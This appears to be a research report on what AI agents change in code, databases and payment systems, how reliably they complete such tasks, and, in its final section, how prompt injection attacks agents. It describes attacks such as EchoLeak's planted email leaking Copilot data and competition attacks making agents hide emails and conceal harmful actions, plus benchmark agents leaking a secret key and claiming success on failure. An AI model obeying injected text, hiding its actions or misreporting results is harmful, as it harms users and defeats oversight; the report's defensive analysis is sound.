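Claude Code has the lowest median churn of any group, 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Churn divides follow-up commits by the size of the pull request, and Claude Code's median pull request has 495 changed lines, while a person's has 52. At those sizes, two or three follow-up commits are enough to produce either churn figure. When Kraishan counted follow-up commits without dividing by size, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

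Pull request size also affects the security results. Kraishan searched the new code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into a program, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but a 500-line pull request has many more places for such a pattern than a 50-line one.

Studies that follow individual lines of code have reached opposite conclusions. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that lines written by people survived longer than lines written by agents over periods of up to three weeks. Other studies found little difference, or found that some agents' code needs less follow-up. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the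 methods. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 versions of the analysis, which differed, for example, in whether they counted lines or pull requests and whether they compared agents and people within the same project.

Whether Devin's code appears to be modified sooner than human code depends on the statistical method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the comparison across projects showed that people modified Devin's code sooner. When the researchers accounted for the connection between lines in the same project, only 3 did, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. The correction is needed because a programmer can delete a thousand lines in one commit, and an analysis that counts that single decision as a thousand pieces of evidence will find significant differences almost anywhere.

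Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, stayed unmodified longer than human code in more versions of the analysis than chance would explain. This is weak evidence in the code's favour, since a line can survive because it works or because nobody has looked at it. The most stable result, found in every version, is that people made most of the later changes to agents' code.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

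Public projects can't show what happens when a whole company adopts agents. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
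|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that someone merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its level in early 2025, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The raw increase also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that the tools raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Two stricter methods give smaller effects that aren't clearly different from zero.

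The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but it means the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Applying those shares to the first row of the table gives an increase from about two unmerged pull requests per developer per month to almost seven.

The share of pull requests that revert earlier work fell slightly, which argues against a sudden collapse in quality. Reverts per developer still rose by a factor of about 1.4 because there was so much more code. But developers can only revert faults they notice. Pull requests tripled while the group of reviewers grew by half, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without writing anything. If people read less of the code, some faults will stay in it for longer, and a steady revert rate over a short period can't rule this out. He et al. make a similar reservation and note that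 the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies should expect smaller effects.

Agents' changes also often get little review in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests to popular projects in the AIDev dataset, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on these pull requests.

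*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides a better comparison, with data from 224 AI developers and other organisations that have notable AI projects. Someone other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very productive people whose work gets little review.

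### More code than finished software

An agent's code changes affect users only if they are released. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised the number of lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%.

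The study is better known for its combined figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases, but these cover slightly different tools. Only the commit figure includes agents that work autonomously, because the researchers calculated no release effect for them, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%, so the fair comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a very large gap.

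Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that comes after the writing, such as review and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In a standard version of their production function, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, the output of one stage is:

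```text
output = (½ × code^ρ + ½ × human effort^ρ)^(1/ρ),   where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3
```

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.4 while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.23. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26.

This explanation fits the data but isn't the only possible one. Developers may also use easily produced code for experiments that they never meant to release. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The difference between code and releases is mildly good news for safety, because many of the changes that agents make in repositories never touch a working system. It also makes the number of commits a poor measure of how much agents change in the world.

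### Writing to a database

Code normally passes through several checks before it affects a customer, but a command to a live database takes effect at once unless someone has built in a check.

To protect against half-finished changes, databases let a program group several commands into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The program ends the transaction with `COMMIT` to keep the changes or `ROLLBACK` to cancel them. Suppose the support agent forgets to limit an address change to one customer:

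```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers SET address = '8 Station Road, Leeds';
-- the database reports that 8,412 rows have changed
ROLLBACK;
```

The agent expected to change one row, so a count of 8,412 shows a mistake. `ROLLBACK` restores every address, but it would not restore them after a `COMMIT`.

Many database programs commit each command automatically, so the agent can cancel a change only if someone has arranged for it. A transaction also belongs to one connection, so if the MCP server opens a new connection for every tool call, the agent can't begin a transaction in one call and cancel it in the next. Putting the check in the tool is safer. The shop's developer could write `update_customer_address` so that it commits only if exactly one row has changed, and it wouldn't matter whether the model reads the number. With `execute_sql`, which accepts any command, the developer can't know in advance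 how many rows should change.

After a commit, recovery depends on backups. Suppose that at two in the morning the agent overwrites all customer addresses with one on Station Road, and an employee notices at nine. If the shop keeps both a backup and a log of later changes, an engineer can rebuild the database as it was just before two. This older version lacks everything customers did in the next seven hours, including their orders, so the engineer has to copy the old addresses into the live database without overwriting genuine changes made since two. Correcting the database does not redirect parcels that left the warehouse at eight for Station Road.

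Schema migrations are risky because reverting one doesn't necessarily restore the data it deleted. A migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column for postcodes or removing one for fax numbers. Developers usually write migrations as files and keep them in version control with their other code. But if an agent removes the fax column and someone later reverts the file, the reversal can only create an empty column with the old name, because the fax numbers were never in the repository. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, can cancel a structural change before the transaction commits, while MySQL commits most such changes immediately.

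A test copy of a database lets an agent try a migration without changing the live one. This works well if the agent has a password only for the copy. If it can also reach the live database, one wrong line in a settings file can send the test commands there. A copy with real customer data also needs protection, since the agent can leak an address from the copy as easily as from the original.

Outsiders can't count agents' database writes the way they count pull requests, because companies don't publish their databases. A company can check its own database log, but the log records which account sent a command, not which person or program was using it. If employees and agents share an account, the company can't tell which of them changed a record. Giving each agent its own account would solve this and take little work.

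### Tools that can pay

As part of a project with the Bank of England, Stein counted the public MCP servers that can make payments. There were 46 in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency. Stein also sorted the tools by level of autonomy, which matters because a tool that prepares a payment for a person to confirm is much less dangerous than one that sends the money itself.

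The number of payment servers grew about 26-fold, but the number of public agent tools of all kinds grew even faster over roughly the same period. The increase is therefore not evidence that developers are turning to payments in particular. Counts of published tools also don't measure how often agents use these servers or how much money moves through them.

A count of transactions would also need care, because developers test payment software a great deal. Payment companies offer test modes that move no money, and many cryptocurrencies have test networks whose coins are worthless. Even on a real network, a developer may send the same few cents back and forth between two accounts to test an agent. Anyone can look up transfers on a public blockchain (the shared record of a cryptocurrency), but the record shows only account numbers, not whether an agent was in control. A useful measure of agents'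 payments would count only completed transfers of real money to someone else, and it should give their value as well as their number.

How far someone can undo a payment depends on the payment system. A shop can usually cancel a card payment before it collects the money and refund it afterwards, and the cardholder can dispute the charge with the bank. With a bank transfer, the sender's bank can ask for the money back, but may need the recipient's consent to get it. A cryptocurrency transfer doesn't go through a bank. The agent's software signs it with a secret key, and once the network has confirmed it, normally only the recipient can send the money back. The issuers of some digital coins can freeze them, but freezing doesn't by itself return them to the sender.

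An agent that buys the wrong shares can sell them again, but only at the current price, so the shop or investor bears any loss. Stein cites a server for the trading platform MetaTrader; the server's downloads come mainly from Cyprus.

Some errors are easy to prevent, such as the double refund after a dropped connection. Many payment services let a program attach a unique key to each payment, so that repeating the request with the same key doesn't make a second payment. The key doesn't prevent a payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong recipient, because the service can't check the request against what the user intended.

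### Undoing the same kind of mistake

The three systems differ in who is likely to notice a mistake and in what that person can still do about it:

| | How people notice | How they undo it | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Tests, reviewers, faults in the running program | Revert the commit | Effects of the code while it ran |
| Committed database change | Row counts, checks on the data, customer complaints | Restore from a backup and log | Changes since the backup, if there is no log |
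| Card payment | Account statement, customer complaint | Refund or dispute | Fees and time |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | Account balance, missing payment | Ask the recipient | Usually the whole amount |

The time available to undo an error differs between these systems. A programmer can still revert a fault in code that went unnoticed for a year, though with more work. If a company keeps its backups for 30 days and a customer reports a wrong address after 40, the backups no longer contain the correct one. A cryptocurrency transfer may be impossible to reverse even a minute later.

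Whether an action can be undone depends on the owner's preparations as well as on the command. Deleting a customer record is a minor problem if the shop can restore it from a tested backup, but a serious one otherwise. No backup can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so the only useful protections are those in place before the payment, such as a spending limit or a short list of permitted recipients.

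The categories also overlap, because code controls databases and payments. If a coding agent introduces a bug that makes the shop refund every returned parcel twice, a programmer can revert the commit within minutes of finding it, but the shop still has to write to each customer to get the money back.

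## How reliably agents complete tasks that change something

Pull requests and database logs show what an agent changed, but often not whether it made the changes it should have. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and its designers decide the correct results in advance. Researchers can then run an agent many times on a copy of a system and count how often it succeeds. In tests from 2026, the best agents completed most short tasks on a single attempt, but they were much less likely to succeed on every attempt at the same task. They fully completed only about a fifth of long tasks.

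### Comparing the final state

Suppose a tester makes two copies of the shop's database, changes the address of customer C-1042 in one, and asks an agent to make the same change in the other. When the agent stops, a program compares the copies, and the agent passes only if they match. An agent that updates C-1042 correctly but also changes C-1024 therefore fails.

The comparison ignores the steps an agent took, so one that saves a wrong address and then corrects it still passes. It also covers only what is in the copy of the database, so it won't detect that an agent emailed the customer's new address to a stranger.

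Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used this method in *τ-bench* (tau-bench) to test customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy while it reads and changes a database. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and address changes, and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes only if the return is the only change in the database and the agent's messages include both amounts she could have saved, 54.04 and 41.64.

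A pass doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. Some tasks require no change because the correct response is to refuse a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

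*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors in the answer key, ambiguous instructions or similar faults. Agents scored considerably higher on the remaining 26. Old airline scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents could do, since some tasks gave agents credit for doing nothing and others penalised correct work.

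Later versions have corrected many of these tasks and added new ones. τ²-bench has 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). Its successor, τ³-bench, adds banking and spoken conversations (*SEATauBench*, 2026). Another benchmark, AppWorld, has separate tests for unintended changes (*When Interfaces Speak*, 2026). These tests are useful when several final states are acceptable and an exact match would be too strict.

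### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles a thousand address changes a day needs an agent that gets the same kind of request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is:

```text
pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)
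```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the benchmark averages this share over all tasks.

For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a single-attempt rate of 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

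Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but this shortcut overestimates on average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, the chance of two successes in a row is 25%. If many testers each run two trials, a quarter will see no successes, half will see one and a quarter will see two. Squaring each tester's success rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% respectively, which averages 37.5% across all testers. The formula gives 100% for testers who saw two successes and 0% for the rest, so its average is the correct 25%.

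Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. The agent with 6 successes in 8 trials has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of those trials include at least two successes. Pass@k makes sense when tests can pick out the best of several drafts, but it makes little sense for refunds, because a shop can't issue four different refunds and then choose which one takes effect.

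In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. This is better for a shop than failures spread evenly across tasks, provided the shop can find out which tasks are safe to hand over.

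*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 on simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner from Tencent, the Chinese technology company where some of the researchers work. The 323 tasks require changing 25 database rows on average, and one requires changing 221. A request may refer to all the unavailable songs among a user's favourites without naming them, so the agent has to find every one before it acts. The agent fails a task if even one row is missing or extra. Each model attempted every task three times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the database.

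The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved all three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 50.8% | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 17.3% | 36.2% | 46.4% |

On more than a quarter of the tasks, even the best model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. These tasks are the most troublesome in practice, because a company that sees the agent complete one once may conclude that the agent can do it.

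Agents did better when Zheng and colleagues let them write short programs that call the tools. Opus 4.8's average rose to 81.1%, and it solved 68.7% of tasks all three times. Across all models, the average number of tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16, because one program can work through a whole list. The comparison may not be exact, because the results with code probably don't cover all 323 tasks. The unrounded share that Opus 4.8 solved all three times, 68.66%, would be 221.8 of the 323, which is not a whole number.

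The failure rates are higher than a company should expect on routine requests, because Zheng and colleagues removed tasks that a weak model found easy. They also kept a task only if at least two of three strong models, with full access to the database, reproduced the answer. This check removes many faulty answer keys, but not those with a mistake that the models share.

### A hundred steps at 99%

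Errors can also add up within a single attempt. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one mistake spoils the result, and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right. It then completes the task in about 37% of attempts (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90%.

Real agents do better than this model predicts if they check and repair their work. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open the right one, and a failed test may reveal a bad edit in time to fix it. If an agent still makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its completion rate is 90%.

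The steps aren't independent either. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong. Failures then concentrate in fewer attempts, so more attempts succeed completely than the simple model predicts.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. An agent that overwrites an address can restore the old one if it had read it first, but it usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment. A 1% error rate is therefore much worse for payments than for file edits, even when the tasks have the same number of steps.

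### Tests with real MCP servers

E-Bench's tools use MCP, but the products behind them are imitations. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 real servers with 220 tools. Its 1,000 requests don't name any tool, and almost all require at least two servers. For each request, the agent gets 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last of the 20 models with 40.2%. An automated diagnosis classed 37% of the failures as problems with tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool. In the other 63%, the agent made errors such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early, or misreading or wrongly combining what it had found.

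However, the scores are based on the agent's final answer, not on whether it left the servers in the right state. A language model compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit. If the list has four facts, the agent can get one completely wrong and still pass. It could also change the wrong record and pass if its answer was right. The 82.2% is therefore a rate of mostly correct answers and can't be compared with E-Bench's 73.8%, which is a rate of exactly correct changes.

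*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It connects agents to 28 live servers and includes 104 tasks written with the help of a language model. A program checks whether the tools that the agent calls exist, whether its arguments fit the schema and whether the calls run without an error. An address change for the wrong customer would pass all three checks. A language model then grades how well the agent planned and completed the task. The paper's example task, a report on why some melanomas resist treatment, involves only reading.

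A practical reason for this gap is that live servers are difficult to reset, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so researchers can't easily repeat the same change from the same starting point. Imitation products are easier to reset, but they may lack the odd error messages and rate limits of real ones.

### Long tasks on a computer desktop

OSWorld tests agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The original version has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Zhu and Cai write that the best agent in the first study completed less than 12.2% of them, while people completed 72.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a revised version.

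These tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 longer tasks, which take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow a guide, match receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. A program then checks the final state, with an average of 27 checks per task.

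| Agent, June 2026 | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The partial score helps track progress, but it is a poor measure of how useful an agent is when it changes something. An expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount might earn most of the points, yet the employee would have been better off if the agent had submitted nothing. For tasks that end with a submission or a payment, the rate of full completion is a better measure.

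Counting only fully completed tasks may also undervalue some agents, since a person could quickly correct a small mistake in a draft. A language model grades about 12% of the points, mostly for matters of judgement such as the look of an edited image.

The agents handled individual clicks and commands well. They more often failed because they forgot a condition, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. Recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of every model's activity. The agents left four fifths of the tasks incomplete, so there was clearly more to repair than they noticed. But the percentage doesn't establish how many mistakes they could have fixed, because an agent that makes few mistakes also has little to repair.

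The results also don't cover models released after June 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the first OSWorld rose a lot over time, so the low scores here may soon rise too.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a testing organisation, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter, because it requires a higher success rate.

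The length of task a model can complete reliably depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, meaning its odds of completing an eight-hour task are 1 to 1, and those odds halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are then 2 to 1 for a four-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, for a two-hour task. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, which the model reaches only on tasks of just under five minutes. This slope is hypothetical, and METR's curves differ between models, but an agent that can do a day's work half the time may be dependable only for very short tasks.

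No current benchmark can measure an agent's 99% horizon well, meaning the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. Such a benchmark would need hundreds of short tasks, and if 2% of its answer keys were wrong, even a perfect agent would score below 99%.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly five hours in METR's tests. In OSWorld 2.0, the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed only 20–24% of tasks that take less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems, which Zhu and Cai describe as comparatively clean. They caution that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean anyone can safely leave the agent alone for five hours.

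### Too many tools

An agent's results can also get worse when a company connects it to more servers, because the model has to find the right tool in a longer list. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* cites OpenAI's advice to offer a model fewer than 20 tools at a time. Most of the 1,470 servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256.

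Tang and colleagues tested whether their map of MCP tools could help. They took 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas and gave GPT-5.6-Luna either a plain list of tools or the same tools sorted by function. With the sorted version, the model first chose promising branches and then picked tools from them. Tang and colleagues also repeated the test with 30 and 50 random tools added to each task:

| Tools available | Passed with plain list | Passed with sorted tools |
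|---|---|---|
| Original set, about 15 tools | 61% | 70% |
| 30 more | 64% | 64% |
| 50 more | 54% | 66% |

The largest gain in the study was 12 percentage points, with 50 extra tools. Three other models, tested only with the original tool sets, gained between 1 and 8 points.

With the plain list, the model did slightly better after 30 irrelevant tools were added. The extra tools can hardly have helped, so a difference of a few points may be chance, and the 12-point gain comes from only one model and 100 tasks. The sorted version also makes the model choose tools in planned stages, which may help however the tools are sorted. The test supports organising long lists of tools, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

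Agents can also rule out random tools more easily than similar ones. Microsoft found tools named `search` on 32 servers and tools named `execute_query` on 11. If the shop connects a test database and a live orders database, each with a tool called `execute_query`, choosing the wrong one could be much worse than failing to find a tool. Some applications add the server's name to the tool's name to prevent this.

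Overlapping tools can cause trouble even when the agent recognises each of them. An agent might reach a GitHub project through a browser, a terminal or an MCP server. Microsoft points out that switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them in the terminal, so the agent's next edit could end up on the wrong branch.

Microsoft's survey also found that servers do not always mark error messages as errors, which makes it harder for agents to notice mistakes. An agent that takes an unmarked error for a success may tell a customer that her address has changed when it hasn't. Of 5,983 tool results that the servers had not marked as errors, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 were error messages. That proportion is probably higher than in normal use, because many of the servers needed credentials that Microsoft did not have.

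### Measuring consistency and side effects

Rabanser and colleagues studied reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance with web pages and files. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, but results still varied between runs.

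For each task, they calculated consistency from *p*, the share of runs that succeeded:

```text
consistency = (2p − 1)²
```

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in every run or fails in every run, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them. Consistency remained low for all models, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

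This conclusion needs care because the consistency measure counts an agent that always fails as reliable. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four runs out of five, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Any user would prefer the newer agent, and its pass^k score would be higher. The consistency score helps predict whether an agent will repeat its last result, but pass^k better reflects whether a shop can rely on it.

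Most models performed well when the researchers made tools return errors in about a fifth of cases, but many did worse when they reworded the same request. That is a weakness in customer service, where people phrase the same complaint in different ways.

Rabanser and colleagues looked for harmful behaviour by having a language model read the τ-bench conversations and flag broken rules, such as changes made without permission or missing identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. But the test had only 26 tasks, so it could easily miss a disaster that happens once in ten thousand conversations.

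OSWorld 2.0 also checks some of its tasks for side effects. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, along with a file that contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Checking only the finished task could have missed both problems. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

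The newest test of consistency is *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which appeared in October and includes GPT-6 Astra. In its analytical tasks, the right decision may be to go ahead, change course or stop. On one of these types of task, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the tasks where the agent should stop. If it got one of those right once, it got it right in all three attempts. These tasks test judgement more than the ability to change a system, but an agent that can't reliably tell when to stop is risky with any tool that can make changes.

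### Differences between a test and a live system

A company can't reset its live database after every attempt, as researchers can with a benchmark. If an AI support agent overwrites the wrong address and an employee tells it to try again, the second attempt starts with that mistake still in place. Benchmark scores that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds are therefore a poor measure of how reliably agents make live changes.

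In a benchmark, a program detects a wrong address at once. The shop has no such check, so it may learn of the error only when a parcel goes missing. An agent that fails more often but reports its failures could therefore be safer than one that rarely fails but always claims success. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models state their confidence more accurately on average. On GAIA, however, the models had become no better at distinguishing their failed attempts from their successful ones.

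Other people change a live system while the agent works. A customer might correct her address between the agent's lookup and its update, which would then overwrite the correction. Only 10 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks change in a relevant way during the attempt. Zhu and Cai say that published benchmarks also tend to omit live permissions, interfaces that change over time and incidents that emerge only after long use. The customers in τ-bench are simulated, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

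Live agents' tasks are in some ways easier than benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers look for tasks that are hard for current models, whereas the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly gave their agents fixed workflows and limited permissions. An agent that solves 59% of E-Bench's tasks every time could well handle nearly all of a shop's address changes.

Most benchmarks also count every failure equally. An agent that leaves C-1042's old address in place gets the same zero as one that changes every customer's address to Station Road. Researchers who grade agents by comparing databases could easily tell these failures apart, because the comparison already shows how many rows the agent wrongly changed. If they published that number alongside the pass rate, companies could see how much damage an agent does when it fails.

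## What happens when agents read hostile text or load unsafe tools

In most reliability tests, nobody is trying to mislead the agent. In practice, agents read web pages, emails and files by strangers, some of whom write text they hope an agent will obey. Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows such text as an instruction. A single attempt rarely works against the best models of 2026, but attackers can usually try again.

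### Why models mistake text for instructions

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool definitions and the results of earlier tool calls in one context. Applications label these parts, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight than text from a web page. But the labels, like the rest of the text, only influence what the model writes next, so they can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions on a web page.

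Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. If a program pastes a customer's message into an SQL command, the database may run part of the message. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the message separately, so the database treats the message only as data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that format checks can't reliably give a model the same protection, because natural language has no fixed structure.

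An agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. A programmer who asks a coding agent to install software, for example, wants it to follow the installation guide. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers write text to make that judgement difficult. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

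### An email assistant with different tools

Suppose the shop's owner asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. In one of them, a stranger has included a line asking any AI assistant to call the stranger's offer the most important message of the day.

If the assistant can only read email, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also send email, a line like this might make it forward other messages to the stranger, and if it can make payments, it might pay an invoice the shop doesn't owe. The model makes the same mistake in each case, but the harm depends on its tools. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on safety tests), Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

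### EchoLeak

An assistant may be able to leak data even if it has no tool for sending anything. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found such a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and company files.

Reddy and Gujral describe how an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then make the application displaying it send confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a company that checked only its list of tools would have missed the danger. Companies also have to check what the application does with the model's output.

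Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, saying it knew of no use against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack on a widely used product was possible, but it does not show that anybody lost data.

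Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production AI system. That claim needs some qualification because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. The earlier attack worked only if the user clicked a link. A related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, was harder to spot because the data leaked from OpenAI's servers, where the user's company could not monitor it.

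### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan worked with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes to run a large public competition testing AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

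Participants succeeded in 3.2% of attempts overall, and their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer and 2.5% against coding agents.

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and hid it in about half of those. The same calculation gives a rate of roughly 2% for Opus 4.5. A wrong payment can cost the shop money whether or not the agent hides it, but an employee who learns of it at once has a better chance of stopping it.

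Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made attacks easier than they would normally be. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

The results depend heavily on which attacks are used. In the competition, 0.5% of attack attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the rate was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. On an older Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the rate was 4.7%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In Anthropic's browser tests, it was 8.0% without added safeguards.

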